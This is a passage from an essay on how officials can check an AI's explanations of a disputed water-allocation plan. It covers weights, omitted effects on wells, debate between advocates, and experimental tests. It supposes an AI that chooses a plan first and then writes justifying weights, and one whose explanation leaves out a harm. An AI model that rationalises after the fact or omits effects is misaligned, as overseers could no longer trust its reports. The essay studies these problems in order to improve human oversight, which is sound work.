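Nobody can look up the right weights, but an official can compare the ones used with her own values, especially if she knows how much they affect the total. If she thinks each €1 million of lost farm income should count for 3 points instead of 2, the farms' loss becomes 27 points and the total falls from +8 to −1. The plan stops being worthwhile at a weight of about 2.9. She can then ask whether her own weight would be higher than that, a question she couldn't get from a rationale saying that the plan "balances the needs of all users".

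This works only if the AI used the weights in the table to choose the plan. A language model could choose a plan first and then write weights that justify it. As a partial check, the official could ask for a new plan with the farm weight set to 3 and see whether the recommendation changes. If the AI still recommends the same plan, the table probably doesn't accurately describe how it chose.

Now suppose water seeping from the farms' irrigation channels also feeds the wells of 1,000 village households. With less irrigation, the wells run dry. If the official considers the permanent loss of a household's only supply 20 times worse than a summer cut, this effect adds −10 points, bringing the plan's total to −2, and she would refuse it.

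The table omits the wells. Every number in it can be correct, the hydrologist can confirm the river flows, and the official can agree with all three weights. She can't object to the weight given to the wells, because the AI didn't give them one. Most people in Park and colleagues' experiment overlooked missing steps in an AI's moral reasoning, even though these left a gap in the argument. Here the argument would look complete, so the official could find the omission only by knowing something about groundwater or talking to the villagers.

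### Can people be wrong about their own values?

People are the authority on their own values, so perhaps nobody can call it an error when they accept an AI's proposal. An official who is torn between farms and towns might reasonably follow a thoughtful recommendation. She might also find several plans acceptable, in which case approving any of them is no mistake.

But her authority does not extend to facts. She can't approve the drying of wells based on her values if she doesn't know it will happen. She is also ruling on behalf of farmers and villagers who may not share her values.

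In the trolley experiment, Krügel and colleagues assigned the advice at random, so the groups given opposite advice should have held similar values beforehand, yet they gave very different verdicts. Many of the judgments must therefore have depended on which advice people read. If officials behaved the same way, their approval would mostly repeat the AI's recommendation, even if they sincerely agreed with it.

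Appealing to the official's own values would not solve this, because the same value can support opposite decisions. In an example from *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, someone who cares most about family could turn down a promotion to spend time with the children, or take it to support them. An official who cares most about fairness could likewise hear that fairness means giving every household the same supply, or that it means respecting the farmers' long-held water rights. The researchers conclude that a person's acceptance of an AI's judgment is not enough to show that the AI shares their values.

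Someone who knows she has no firm view may also choose to defer to the AI. This can be sensible, but her approval then provides no independent check on the AI's values, so the government should not count it as one.

### Facts and opponents

Explanations can also reveal facts that change a ruling, as they did when Chan's participants learned that a lending AI penalised women or non-White borrowers. Similarly, the table for the water proposal could show an official that the AI gives each farm's income less weight than she would.

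This is good evidence for disclosing facts and weights, but much weaker evidence for providing prose arguments for the plan. The disclosure in Chan's experiment helped because it concerned something participants cared about and could recognise. Disclosure also helps only if people want to know. Chan's participants avoided the explanations when their bonuses depended on repayment, and an official whose party has promised the towns more water might not ask about the wells.

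An opposing advocate might mention what the AI left out. In the COVID-19 debates, people accepted about half as many wrong answers when a second AI argued the other side. An advocate for the farms would have good reason to bring up the wells, since they are an argument against taking the farms' water.

An advocate can only point out omitted effects that it knows about. Two copies of the same model could both be unaware of an effect on groundwater, and then neither would mention it. A villager would be more useful here than a second AI that argues better. Advocates should also be more useful for finding omitted effects than for deciding how much weight each effect deserves, because an official can check whether an effect is real by sending someone to look at a well. Irving and Askell think debate cannot be useful when the judge has nothing to check, as when two people argue over the result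 of a coin toss that the judge did not see.

Even an honest advocate with the right facts can lose if the judge misunderstands the question. In an informal trial that Irving and Askell describe, two people debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who decided the liar was telling the truth. The honest debater didn't realize that the layperson had misunderstood the question, so the mistake was never corrected. Irving and Askell then let a judge ask questions during the next debate. Officials should also be able to ask questions, and advocates should ask them to restate the choice before arguing about it.

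### Would it be better to give no explanation?

Withholding explanations would not protect the official from undue influence, since recommendations alone sway people too. If the AI only recommended that the farms lose water, she would know even less about who would be harmed.

She also needs explanations for purposes other than this ruling. Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions on individual cases and accept that explanations may help people audit an AI or find faults in it. A table of weights from 50 plans might show that the AI consistently undervalues rural households, a pattern nobody could see in one plan. Farmers who lose their water also deserve to know why, as people who lose a court case do.

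A better alternative is to separate the evidence from the recommendation. The official could first see several plans with the predicted effects of each, have the hydrologist check them, and ask the affected groups what is missing. She would then write down her own ruling before reading what the AI recommends and why. Research on this arrangement is mixed. Kornowicz found no benefit from giving people evidence without a recommendation, but the people in that study only got a rearrangement of facts they already had, whereas an official would get forecasts she could not have made herself.

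Irving and Askell suggest delay as a fallback when people are unsure, since doing nothing usually keeps things as they are and is hopefully safe. But in a drought, leaving the water where it is also harms people. The region could reduce the danger by trying the plan in one valley for a year and monitoring the wells, which would let people judge part of the plan by its results.

### Tests that need no answer key

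Fok and Weld distinguish grading reliance by outcome from grading it by strategy. When nobody knows the right ruling, researchers can't grade outcomes, but they can still test whether the way people decide responds to the right things.

**Arguing for the opposite.** Researchers could randomly give half of a group the AI's case for moving the water and the other half its case for leaving it with the farms. If 70% of the first half and 30% of the second approve the move, at least 40% of people would rule differently depending on which case they read. If the figures are 70% and 65%, most rulings depend on something other than the advice, which could be good judgment, stubbornness, or loyalty to a party.

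Krügel and colleagues used this test on the trolley dilemma and included groups that received only a recommendation. A test on the water plan would also need such groups to isolate the effect of the arguments.

It would also need cases of similar quality, since people might resist a case only because it is badly written. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* offers a way to check part of this. The researchers wrote replies recommending each of two decisions on the basis of each of two values. They then asked 42 people, who did not know the intended answers, to identify the recommendation and the value behind it. Readers had to identify both correctly at least 85% of the time, and almost as often when they did not share the value as when they did. This shows that the replies were equally clear, but not that they were equally persuasive.

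An experiment could plant an omission in the AI's explanation. Everyone would receive the same documents about the region, including a page on the wells. One group would also get an explanation of the plan that mentions the wells, another would get an explanation that leaves them out, and a third would get only the recommendation. Afterwards, everyone would list the plan's drawbacks.

Suppose 40% approve the plan when the explanation mentions the wells and 70% when it does not. The wells then matter to people, and many readers of the incomplete explanation didn't consider them. If these readers list the wells less often than people given only the recommendation, the explanation probably discouraged them from reading the documents. If they list the wells more often, the explanation probably helped them, despite the gap in approval. Park and colleagues ran a simpler version when they removed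 steps from an AI's moral reasoning. The method can detect only omissions the researchers have thought of.

A related test is to change a detail that should not matter. Irving and Askell cite an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés. Employers responded differently to otherwise identical résumés depending on whether the name sounded White or African American. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a reply, but most people would agree that the name should not affect who gets one. Researchers could swap the names of two districts in the water plan and see whether officials still take water from the same one.

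Officials could read the evidence and write down a ruling with their reasons before seeing the AI's proposal. Landes and colleagues also recorded judgments before and after advice. If an official changes her ruling and cites an effect she had missed, the explanation has probably informed her. If she changes it without citing anything new, she may have deferred to the AI, although people can't always report what changed their minds.

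Asking officials to rule before they see the AI's proposal may itself change the result. Researchers should therefore show a random half of the officials the proposal from the start, as Xu and colleagues did with some of their doctors. If that half agrees with the AI much more often than the other half, the order influenced their rulings. The difference would not show which group ruled better, because people may also stick with a wrong first answer.

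**Asking again later.** A month later, the same officials could rule again with the evidence in front of them but without the AI's argument. If approval falls from 70% to 50%, but does not fall among officials who never read the argument, the argument's influence was partly temporary. If approval stays at 70%, officials may have good reasons for approving, or may remember their first ruling and want to be consistent. The misinformation effect that Spitzer and colleagues found shows that bad influence can also last.

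Officials who share a prejudice against the villages, for instance, could pass all of these tests and still rule badly. Irving and Askell point out that even a method of picking good judges without an answer key has to be checked against known answers at least once. Researchers could therefore start with factual questions and see whether people whose answers hold up under reversal and delay are also better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. If they are, that would justify more confidence in the tests on questions of value. It is uncertain how much more, because Irving and Askell say it is an open question whether skill at judging arguments carries over from one subject to another.
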